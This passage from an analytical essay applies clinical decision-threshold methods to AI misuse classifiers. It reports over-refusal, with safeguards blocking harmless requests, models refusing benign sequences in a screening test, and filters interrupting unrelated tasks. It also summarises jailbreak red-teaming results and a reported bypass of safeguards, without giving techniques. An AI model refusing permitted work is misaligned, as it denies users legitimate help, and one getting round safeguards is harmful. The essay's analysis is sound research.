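SE is the standard error, about a quarter of the desired width of the confidence interval. Their example is a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate, an outcome that occurred in 43% of them. Estimating a sensitivity of 87% to within about five percentage points takes 413 patients. If the outcome occurred in one in 10,000 people, the same precision would take about 1.8 million people.

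For net benefit divided by prevalence, they use a formula by Marsh and colleagues:

n = (1/SE²) × [Se(1 − Se)/π + w²Sp(1 − Sp)/(1 − π) + w²(1 − Sp)²/(π(1 − π))]

Here Se is sensitivity, Sp is specificity, π is prevalence, and w is the odds of the threshold divided by the odds of the prevalence. For the test in the opening example, a confidence interval 0.2 wide would require about 384,000 people at a threshold of 0.01% and 4.2 million at 0.1%. The higher threshold makes false positives count ten times as much, which also magnifies any error in the estimated prevalence. Researchers therefore can't tell how large their study has to be until they know which threshold applies.

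Calibration is also hard to check. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validation studies of the COVID-19 model with 100 patients each, assuming its predictions were exactly right. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated calibration curves still showed observed risks anywhere from about 0 to 30%. A doctor with a threshold of 0.01% would need to distinguish risks hundreds of times smaller than 5%.

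A common rule of thumb is that a calibration curve needs at least 200 events and 200 non-events, which would take about two million people at a prevalence of one in 10,000. Riley and colleagues consider such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on how the predicted risks are distributed. Even the AUC, which does not measure calibration, needs many events. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, a paper by suicide prediction researchers, concluded that the AUC can be used without concern from about 1,000 events, which would take ten million people at this prevalence.

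Researchers can save effort by collecting all the known cases and only a sample of the non-cases, but they then have to correct for the artificially high prevalence. Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, tested this with a breast cancer model and data from the Rotterdam study. In the full cohort, there were 1.69 times as many cancers as the model predicted. In the samples enriched with cases, this ratio was 18.38, but it fell to 1.68 when the researchers weighted each person by the inverse of their probability of selection.

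Weighting removes the bias, but it can make the estimate of false positives very unstable. Suppose researchers keep all 100 cases from a million people and sample 1,000 of the others. Each sampled non-case then represents about 1,000 people. If the model flags one of them, the estimate is about 1,000 false positives per million people, and if it flags two, about 2,000. Enrichment also doesn't help if the harm is so rare that hardly any cases are known.

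Whether a larger study is worthwhile depends on how widely people will use the model. In *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024) propose calculating how much a study of a given size is expected to increase net benefit. Researchers can then multiply this gain by the number of people affected and subtract the cost of the study. If a study of a million people would gain one true positive per million decisions, it would be pointless for a clinic with 10,000 patients but would gain 1,000 true positives for a system making a billion decisions.

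### How people handle small probabilities

Asking people for a threshold of 0.01% requires them to keep track of a denominator of 10,000, and many fail to do this even with small numbers. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* describes an experiment by Denes-Raj and Epstein in which most people preferred eight chances in 100 of winning to one in ten. Eight chances seem better than one if you overlook the other 92. Paying attention helps only somewhat. In a Japanese survey, *Conducting Online Behavioral Research Using Crowdsourcing Services in Japan*, 73% of participants who passed an attention check chose the option with the higher probability, compared with 62% of those who failed it.

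The format of a number also affects how large a risk seems. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) asked 700 people in the UK to rate five risks of dying from the disease, from 0.1% to 20%, on an unnumbered slider. Some saw percentages and others saw frequencies, such as 10 in 1,000. When given no further information, people rated every risk higher as a frequency. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* suggests that a format such as "1 in 100" may evoke more emotion because people can imagine the one person affected.

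Context had a much stronger effect than format. Some participants learned that the 0.1% risk was for an 85-year-old man with two health conditions and that the 20% risk was for a healthy 30-year-old man. They rated the 0.1% risk higher, although it was 200 times smaller. They may have trusted their knowledge of the disease more than the numbers, which would be reasonable. But an interviewer who wants to elicit a threshold needs people to respond to the numbers.

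Risk ladders, which show a risk's position on a vertical scale, raise the same question as decision curves. Freeman and colleagues randomly assigned 1,820 people to see a risk of 0.1% or 12% on either a linear or a logarithmic ladder. They expected the logarithmic ladder to make risks seem larger, since it moves all but the lowest ones up the scale. Some people they had interviewed also found it confusing. Their guidelines recommend a linear scale that ends at a suitable maximum, with percentages as the main format and frequencies out of 10,000 for balance.

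That is sensible advice for telling people their own risk of dying from COVID-19. It doesn't help elicit very low thresholds, because 0.01% and 0.1% are in almost the same place on a linear ladder that goes up to 20%. A researcher could ask for the threshold both as a percentage and as a number of false positives, and show respondents any contradiction between their answers.

### When more lives don't count for much more

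The harm-benefit ratio can also be wrong because people don't scale the benefit with the number of lives at stake. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 people to imagine being a government minister with up to £100,000 to spend on each of 12 projects to save people from floods. For projects in the UK, the average amounts were:

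| Lives saved | Amount per life | Total for the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £13,175 | £13,175 |
| 5 | £2,972 | about £14,900 |
| 32 | £721 | about £23,100 |
| 10,812 | £7.04 | about £76,100 |

The £100,000 limit partly explains the last row, since it allowed no more than £9.25 per life. But only two or three participants gave the maximum in any of the first three rows, and across those rows the total less than doubled while the number of lives rose 32-fold. If people judged the benefit of preventing a disaster this way, they would undervalue saving 32 lives about 18-fold relative to saving one, and their threshold for acting would be about 18 times too high. The sample was small and the money hypothetical, so the exact factor is unreliable.

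Other surveys show that people can respond to scale without responding in proportion to it. *Estimating a constant WTP for a QALY* calls it weak scope sensitivity when people pay more for a larger health gain, and strong scope sensitivity when they pay roughly in proportion. Among the 8,905 people in *Valuing a Reduction in the Risk of Chronic Kidney Disease* who passed a probability test and did not rush through the survey, more were willing to pay a given price for the larger of two risk reductions. This is evidence of weak sensitivity, but a harm-benefit ratio requires strong sensitivity. A survey about a warning system for disease outbreaks, *Willingness to pay for health gains*, found that people would pay about 39% more to prevent a catastrophic scenario than a basic one.

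Some people won't give up any amount of certain values, which psychologists call "protected", for any gain in something else. Someone who treats life as a protected value may accept any number of false positives to save one life, like the non-traders in the screening studies. But if acting on false positives occasionally kills someone, both acting and not acting violate the protected value, so refusing to trade no longer determines which to choose.

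### Building a large ratio from smaller ones

Health economists face a similar problem when they compare a mild illness with death. In a standard gamble, they might ask what risk of death a person would accept to be cured of hay fever. Many people would refuse any risk, and others would have to choose between numbers such as one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Chaining replaces this question with several easier ones, each about two outcomes closer in severity.

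Suppose a person with a mild illness would accept a treatment that usually restores full health, provided the risk of ending up with a moderate illness was at most 10%. At that limit, the mild illness is as bad as a 10% chance of the moderate one, so the moderate illness is ten times as bad. The person would also accept at most a 5% risk of a severe illness to escape the moderate one, and at most a 5% risk of death to escape the severe one, so each of these outcomes is 20 times as bad as the one before it. Death is therefore 10 × 20 × 20 = 4,000 times as bad as the mild illness.

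If a false positive does as much harm as the mild illness, and a true positive prevents a death, the threshold is 1/4,001, or 0.025%. Yet no question involved a risk below 5%. Each intermediate ratio would fit on a regret scale that ends at 100, although the final ratio of 4,000 to 1 would not.

Chaining ratios multiplies their errors. If all three ratios are too high by a factor of two, the result is eight times too high, at 32,000 instead of 4,000. If all three are too low by the same factor, the result is 500. The threshold could then be anywhere from 0.003% to 0.2%. The test in the opening example would be the best policy at 0.003% and at 0.025% (the threshold for a ratio of 4,000), but at 0.2% it would be worse than treating no one.

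Independent errors would partly cancel. Three typical errors of a factor of two would combine to a factor of about 3.3, because their squares add on a logarithmic scale. But people who are insensitive to scope would probably understate every ratio, so their errors would all be in the same direction. If the true ratio at each of three steps were 10 and people answered 5, the chain would give 125 instead of 1,000.

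An interviewer can check a chain by asking a question that skips a step. In the example, the person should accept a 0.5% risk of severe illness (10% × 5%) to escape the mild illness. If they accept 2% instead, the direct answer gives a ratio of 50 and the chain gives 200. The answers then conflict, but the check doesn't show which of them is wrong.

A person can also accept every step of the chain and still reject the result. The questions are about how someone weighs risks to their own health, but a screening programme might make 4,000 people mildly ill to save one other person's life. Using the chain for that decision assumes that small harms to many people add up to one large harm, which someone could reasonably deny.

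## How are errors weighed in AI safety classifiers today?

A misuse filter is a safety classifier that looks for dangerous requests, such as a request for instructions for making a chemical weapon. These requests are presumably rare and potentially disastrous, so developers have to use very low thresholds and very large exchange rates.

In November 2026 these filters were delaying new AI models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that they "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The six-week delay in Johnson's headline refers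 instead to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model, which the company postponed mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Any standard for misuse classifiers has to cover false alarms as well as missed attacks, because a filter could catch every attack by blocking everything.

### A budget for false alarms

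Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe an early version of Anthropic's filters. One classifier checks what the user writes and another checks the model's answer as it appears. To set the two cut-offs, the researchers tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most attacks within three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more false positives than without the filter, in longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations
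- at most 5% false positives on single questions from WildChat
- at most 5 percentage points more false positives on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous

A urologist who worked this way would choose the PSA cut-off that found the most cancers while sending no more than, say, 5% of healthy men for a biopsy. They wouldn't need to decide how bad a missed cancer is.

The paper reports on three versions of the filter:

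| Version | Refusals | Evidence about missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% of traffic | No universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of attempts |
| Improved version for the same weapons | About 1.74% of traffic | Fewer successes than the prototype on a sample of the same attacks |
| Version for chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter | Blocked 95% of new test attacks, against 14% without the filter |

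The paper's summary reports 3,000 hours of attacks and a 0.38-point increase in refusals, but these figures describe different systems. People spent the 3,000 hours attacking a prototype that refused nearly half of all traffic. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. The 0.38-point increase comes from a later version with few false alarms, which was tested only with automated attacks.

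In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) simplified the budget to one number, calibrating their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They then paid people to attack four systems. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

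| System | Share of real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but most of the drop didn't come from the new design. The previous design refused only 0.073% when they calibrated it in the same way. The 0.05% and 0.38% also aren't directly comparable, since the 0.38% is a share of 5,000 conversations and the 0.05% is a share of single queries.

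The 198,000 attempts provide only limited evidence about missed attacks. At the previous design's rate, attackers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in that many attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The rate per attempt also isn't a sensitivity, because it depends on the attackers' skill and persistence. Unlike a tumour being scanned, attackers learn from failed attempts and change their methods to avoid detection.

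The final system gives less weight to one kind of false positive. Its first stage, a check of the model's internal activity that takes very little computing, sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. Fewer than one in 100 of those exchanges ended in a refusal. A false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computing, so the cut-off there can be low, much as a doctor will order a harmless test at a lower risk than would justify treatment. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, starting with a fast classifier that checks whether the content is about biology.

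### Why a false-alarm rate is not a harm ratio

A limit on false alarms shows how many harmless requests a developer is prepared to block, but not what the developer expects to gain in return, which depends on how many dangerous requests there are.

Let π be the prevalence of harmful requests. Let L be the likelihood ratio at the cut-off, meaning how many times more likely a harmful request is than a harmless one to get exactly that score. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request at the cut-off is harmful are L × π/(1 − π). If the cut-off is the right one for the developer's values, these odds equal t/(1 − t), and so

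H/B = L × π/(1 − π)

A limit on the false-alarm rate fixes the cut-off and therefore L, as long as the distribution of scores stays the same among harmful requests and among harmless ones. The implied harm-benefit ratio then rises and falls with the prevalence of harmful requests.

The chemical-weapons filter gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. It gained 81 percentage points of sensitivity (from 14% to 95%) for a loss of 0.38 points of specificity, so the formula used earlier for bowel scans applies:

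| Prevalence of harmful requests | Extra false refusals per extra attack blocked | Exchange rate at the cut-off if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4,691 | 10,000 |

The middle column assumes that all the extra refusals were mistakes and that real attacks resemble the test attacks. It shows the average number of false refusals the filter adds per attack blocked, so the filter is worth having for anyone who would accept at least that many to block one attack. The last column shows the exchange rate at the cut-off itself, using an invented value of L. These rates are higher because requests that barely reach the cut-off are the least likely of all flagged requests to be harmful.

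The same 0.38 points could therefore suit a developer who thinks a missed attack is slightly worse than annoying a few users, or one who thinks it is thousands of times worse. A developer with a fixed harm ratio would have to lower the cut-off when attacks became more common and raise it when they became rarer. A limit on all refusals, including correct ones, would require the opposite. Suppose the limit is 0.05% of traffic and the filter catches every harmful request. If harmful requests rise from 0.01% to 0.04% of traffic, the limit leaves room for false alarms on only 0.01% of traffic, down from 0.04%, so the developer has to raise the cut-off even though harmful requests are more common.

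Prevalence matters even more in tests with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. *BioFirewall* (2026) gives results for models that had to screen 200 biological sequences, 100 of them stand-ins for toxins and 100 benign. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the benign sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 and 18, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Since the task was screening, a refusal was arguably unhelpful in either case, but the counts show how selective the refusals were. Opus 4.8 refused about one benign sequence for every four toxin stand-ins it refused. If it refused real requests at the same rates, and one in 10,000 was harmful, it would refuse about 2,500 harmless requests for each harmful one.

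There are still good practical reasons for a false-alarm budget. Developers can measure false alarms on ordinary traffic, without collecting rare true cases or estimating how much harm a catastrophe would do. Sharma and colleagues wanted to avoid frustrating legitimate users, and Cunningham and colleagues thought the earlier refusal rate had made the filter less viable as a product. Commercial constraints like these can determine the cut-off without anyone measuring harm, as a shortage of biopsies can.

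### A safety margin without a number

In its announcements from the summer of 2026, Anthropic explains its cut-offs by the harm of a missed case. In June it released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which is open to the public and has strong safeguards, and as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that the classifiers would block more harmless requests.

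Biology had the widest margin. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explains that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the harm from misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". In decision curve terms, this was close to "treat all" for biology. Both announcements make clear that a missed case is worse than a false alarm, but neither states how many times worse, so exchange rates of 99 and 9,999 would both be consistent with them.

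In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. The drop doesn't show that Anthropic minds missed cases less, because a better classifier can reduce blocks even if the threshold stays the same. Someone with a very low threshold should block nearly everything when the classifier separates dangerous requests from harmless ones badly, but can let most harmless requests through once it separates them better. The announcement says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content and on research that could serve good or bad ends, but gives no figure for how often.

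Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's filter blocked fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on disruption and not a false-positive rate (The Hacker News, 2026). It is also a share of sessions, not of exchanges. If each exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, a session with 100 exchanges would have a 4.9% chance of at least one. The 5% for Fable 5 and the 0.05% for the 2026 research system could therefore differ a hundredfold even if both filters flagged single exchanges equally often.

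A post on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends the 5% rate by arguing that Anthropic was never going to give the public the unguarded model, so the real alternative was to have everyone use the weaker Claude Opus all the time. Anthropic likewise writes that waiting for a better biology classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. It is fair to compare the filter with "treat all", the policy of giving everyone Opus, but a low rate of blocking can't show that the filter is better. By Hoessly's condition, that depends on the requests the filter doesn't flag. The author still wants the rate to fall to 1% and then 0.1%.

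### What a block costs when another model answers

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the user gets an answer from a weaker model. In the harm-benefit ratio, the harm of a false positive is therefore only the difference between the two models' answers, and the benefit of a true positive is the difference between the help each would give an attacker.

Suppose refusing a request harms a legitimate user by 1 unit and prevents 1,000 units of harm from an attacker, for an exchange rate of 1,000. If having a weaker model answer instead harms the legitimate user by only 0.2 units and still prevents 800 units of harm, the exchange rate rises to 4,000, and the developer should flag requests more readily. If the weaker model is nearly as useful to the attacker and the switch prevents only 100 units of harm, the exchange rate falls to 500.

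There is some evidence of how safeguards affect harmless users. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The two are the same model, but Fable scored 5.1 points lower because its cybersecurity safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. This difference is a better measure of harm than a count of blocks because it reflects how much work users lose. It would still have to be converted into the same units as a prevented attack.

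In June, the US government placed export controls on both models after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, which suggests that blocking this behaviour prevented very little harm. Anthropic still trained a classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted more false alarms in routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Part of the classifier's benefit was presumably that the models could return to the market, so inferring harm from its cut-off would probably overstate how harmful Anthropic considers the behaviour itself, as it would with a cut-off set by a doctor who fears lawsuits.

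Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. These scores would help separate trivial misses from disastrous ones, which a single detection rate counts equally. But the scale covers only misses, so it can't show how many wrongly blocked requests would be worth accepting to prevent a miss.

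Anthropic again chose a wider margin for the newer Fable 5.1 because the model had become better at cyberattacks, according to its system card (the document that describes a model's safety tests). The safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Stopping an attack has a greater benefit when the model is more capable, so a lower threshold makes sense, but this doesn't tell us how much lower it should be.

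Anthropic relaxes the safeguards for some users. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. The formula above supports this even if the estimated harm of an attack stays the same. If vetting makes harmful requests ten times rarer, a request needs a likelihood ratio about ten times higher to justify blocking it. A false alarm also does more harm to a biologist than to someone with a passing question about a virus, which is another reason for a higher cut-off.

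### The clinical formula in a language-model exam

The clinical formula appears, almost unchanged, in research on a different kind of AI error: confident false statements by language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep making these errors partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer as either right or wrong. "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake, so a model loses nothing by guessing.

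They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and scoring it as follows:

- a correct answer earns 1 point
- a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points
- "I don't know" earns 0

If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This is positive only when p is above t. Averaged over n questions, the score is

(correct answers/n) − (wrong answers/n) × t/(1 − t)

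This is net benefit, with answering as the action, a correct answer as a true positive and a wrong answer as a false positive. Never answering is "treat none" and always answering is "treat all". The only difference is that t refers to the probability of being right instead of the risk of disease a doctor would consider.

Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 80 right. A more cautious one answers 50, gets 48 right, and replies "I don't know" to the rest:

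| Confidence target (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Answers everything | Answers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.00 | 0.30 |

(The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong marking, where the model that guesses is far ahead. The curves cross at a target of about 64%. If the exam states the target, a single model could answer everything when the target is low and hold back when it is high, and so do best in every row. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the target written into the instructions. Examiners could then check whether a model's error rate falls as it should when the target rises.

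Kalai and colleagues don't derive the target t from harm. They write that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely real-world harm of a mistake, but that this is impractical because it depends on the problem, the application and the users. They accept targets that are "somewhat arbitrary or even random", provided the model is told them. That works for an exam, which examiners can repeat with other values of t. An assistant that answers patients' questions about drug doses needs a target that reflects what a wrong dose would do to them, and Kalai and colleagues don't say how to choose one.

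## What would a credible cost ratio for an AI safety classifier require?

A developer that wanted to find a harm-benefit ratio for its classifier and defend it publicly could learn from what went wrong when clinical researchers asked doctors and patients for theirs.

### How to ask

Each step below responds to a problem in the clinical studies.

1. Name the action and describe the harm of each error in concrete units. Professionals in one CT study accepted far more false positives when these led to more imaging than when they led to an invasive procedure. A classifier's false alarm could mean a refusal, an answer from a weaker model or a suspended account, so respondents need to know which, and roughly how much work the user would lose. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* sets a good example. It defines the decision as whether a patient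 being considered for a CT scan of the heart's arteries should go straight to an invasive test, and it reports the consequences per 1,000 patients at several thresholds.
2. Ask about one class of harm at a time. A single threshold for all high-grade prostate cancers undervalued the test that found the fast-growing ones. Help with a nerve agent and help with a phishing email need separate questions.
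3. Ask in at least two formats. In Rwanda, respondents' intuitive threshold for treating tuberculosis was more than four times the one their own estimates of harm implied. Someone who would block a request at a 1% risk, but would also accept 10,000 false alarms per catch, has given two answers that differ a hundredfold.
4. Show respondents what their answers imply, and let them revise. Slides about the harms of false positives changed some non-traders' minds in the British bowel cancer study. Respondents should also see what a missed attack could do, or the information will push answers in only one direction.
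5. Record non-traders separately. Including them in an average makes the result depend on the largest number in the questionnaire.
6. Publish the range of ratios before anyone sees how the classifiers perform. Otherwise they may choose the range that flatters their own model, as one diabetes paper did.
7. Compare every classifier with blocking everything and blocking nothing. The bowel cancer patients' median answer implied that everyone should have a colonoscopy, an option the researchers hadn't offered.

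Respondents need to apply their answers to a classifier's error rates to see what those answers imply. Using the developer's real error rates would defeat the purpose of fixing the range in advance, so interviewers should use made-up classifiers with invented error rates.

### Two filters and their break-even points

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. It can use filter A, use the stricter filter B, block everything or block nothing:

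| Policy | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Extra false alarms per extra catch, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 0 | 0 | – |
| Filter A | 90 | 10,000 | 111 |
| Filter B | 99 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Block everything | 100 | 9,999,900 | 9,899,900 |

The last column gives the break-even points. Filter B catches nine more harmful requests than filter A and blocks 90,000 more harmless ones, or 10,000 for each extra catch. Having no filter is best for someone whose exchange rate is below 111, filter A is best between 111 and 10,000, and filter B is best between 10,000 and about 9.9 million. Above that, blocking everything is best.

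Neighbouring rows need to be compared because comparing each filter only with no filter can favour the wrong one. For someone who would accept 5,000 false alarms per catch, filter A is worth 90 − 10,000/5,000 = 88 catches and filter B only 99 − 100,000/5,000 = 79. Yet filter B would still seem acceptable when compared with no filter, since it causes only 1,010 false alarms per catch.

Respondents don't have to name an exact number. Two people with exchange rates of 20,000 and 2 million differ by a factor of 100, yet both should choose filter B. An interviewer could ask whether they would block another 90,000 harmless requests to stop nine more harmful ones and, if so, the remaining 9.9 million to stop the last one. A non-trader has to answer yes to both questions, which amounts to closing the service. Many people would presumably refuse to go that far, which would show that they do have a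 limit.

US regulators use the same approach when they can't put a price on a benefit. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, calls it breakeven analysis and describes how the Department of Justice applied it to rules on wheelchair access to toilets. For one type of toilet room, the costs exceeded the measurable benefits by $32.6 million a year, and people with the relevant disabilities would use those rooms about 677 million times a year. The rule would break even if they valued safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at just under 5 cents per use. For another type of room, the figure was about $2.20. Most people could judge whether dignity is worth more than 5 cents per use, even though few could put a dollar value on it.

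Break-even analysis works less well when respondents' answers fall on both sides of a break-even point. If half would accept 3,000 false alarms per catch and half would accept 30,000, and the break-even point lies between those figures, they disagree about which filter to use. Vickers and colleagues suggest that when a decision curve is equivocal, a fuller decision analysis that specifies the benefits, harms and costs separately may be justified.

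### Separating facts from values

The benefit of blocking a harmful request depends partly on facts, such as the chance that answering it causes an attack. Suppose that chance is one in 100,000 and the attack would kill 1,000 people. The expected loss is 0.01 deaths, or $90,000 at $9 million per death, roughly the value US agencies used when Sunstein was writing. If a false alarm wastes $5 worth of a user's time, the exchange rate is 18,000, and filter B is the better choice. If the chance of an attack is only one in a million, the rate falls to 1,800, and filter A is better. The two filters break even at a probability of about one in 180,000.

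Specialists in weapons or cybercrime are the right people to estimate that probability, but they have no special authority on how many refusals a life is worth. Asking them only for the whole ratio would make it impossible to tell whether they disagreed about the probability or about that tradeoff.

For the factual part, researchers can use structured expert judgement, a family of methods for questioning experts when data are scarce. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), the oldest of these, the Delphi method, established the main principles: several rounds of questions, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, cite evidence that structure improves experts' judgements and blame its limited use on a lack of worked examples. The IDEA protocol has four steps, which *A Methodology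 for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies to AI:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the evidence and makes a first estimate alone, with written reasons.
2. Discuss: the group talks through its disagreements.
3. Estimate: each expert gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. Aggregate: the researchers combine the second estimates mathematically, without requiring consensus.

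Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe another approach, which tests experts on questions from their own field whose answers are known or will become known, and can give more weight to those who do well. This can work for estimating the probability of an attack, but not for the value judgement of how many refusals a life is worth, because that question has no known answer to score people against. Researchers should report the spread of people's answers to it instead of looking for the best judge.

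### What happened when researchers asked AI experts

Early trials on AI risk show how hard even the factual questions are. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop about a criminal group trying to create malware. The researchers told experts that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI and showed them five hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with an AI model that could solve that task but none harder. Their average estimates were 30% to 35% for the models of the time and 40% to 65% for models that could solve the hardest tasks.

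Individual estimates differed widely, and the researchers excluded answers from two experts who had misinterpreted the question. Only seven of the 20 people invited answered every question. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to study it and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) gave experts more time in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study of ransomware attacks on smaller companies. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They agreed much more closely about probabilities than about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack. One expert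 gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

The researchers also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts. Its estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In the full risk model, the human experts' figures implied a much larger increase in risk from AI than the simulated experts' did, sometimes more than ten times as large. A difference that large could change which of filters A and B is preferable, so a developer shouldn't rely on simulated experts alone. An exchange rate has no upper limit, so it is probably one of the quantities on which experts would disagree most.

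In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. For each of 24 risks, experts in that area divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming organisations and governments took no further measures, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the risks. They disagreed most about the probability of extreme outcomes, which largely determine the value of a misuse filter. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

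Definitions of "catastrophic" also differ widely. In this survey, they included more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, uses more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). If the two limits in each definition were equally bad, a death would be equivalent to $100,000 in the survey and $20 million in the law, a 200-fold difference. Neither definition was meant to put a price on a life, and Saeri and colleagues warn that their own limits may not be equivalent. But someone asked how many false alarms they would accept to prevent "a catastrophe" could reasonably have either scale in mind, so the question should specify a number of deaths.

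### Logging, review and blocking

A service can block a flagged request, log it for later investigation, or hold it until a person has reviewed it. These actions differ in how much harm and good they do, so each needs its own threshold.

Suppose that blocking a harmless request does 1 unit of harm and blocking a harmful one does 10,000 units of good. Human review delays harmless users slightly and stops most harmful requests, while logging hardly affects harmless users but only occasionally helps to stop an attacker:

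| Response | Harm if the request is harmless | Benefit if it is harmful | Lowest risk at which to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0001% |
| Human review | 0.1 | 8,000 | 0.0014% |
| Block | 1 | 10,000 | 0.045% |

Each threshold comes from comparing a response with the next milder one. Blocking does 0.9 units more harm and 2,000 units more good than review, so its threshold is 0.9/(0.9 + 2,000), or 0.045%. Without review, the threshold for blocking would be 1/10,001, or 0.01%. The option of review therefore raises the risk at which blocking makes sense, as a good diagnostic test raises the risk at which treatment does. Respondents who are asked only whether to block or answer will give a threshold that is too low for a service with human reviewers.

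In the two-filter example, the average request has a 0.001% risk of being harmful. That is above the threshold for logging and below the one for review, so the service should log every request but send only the more suspicious ones to a person. Anyone who considers logging a serious invasion of privacy would put its harm much higher than 0.001 and might reach a different conclusion.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

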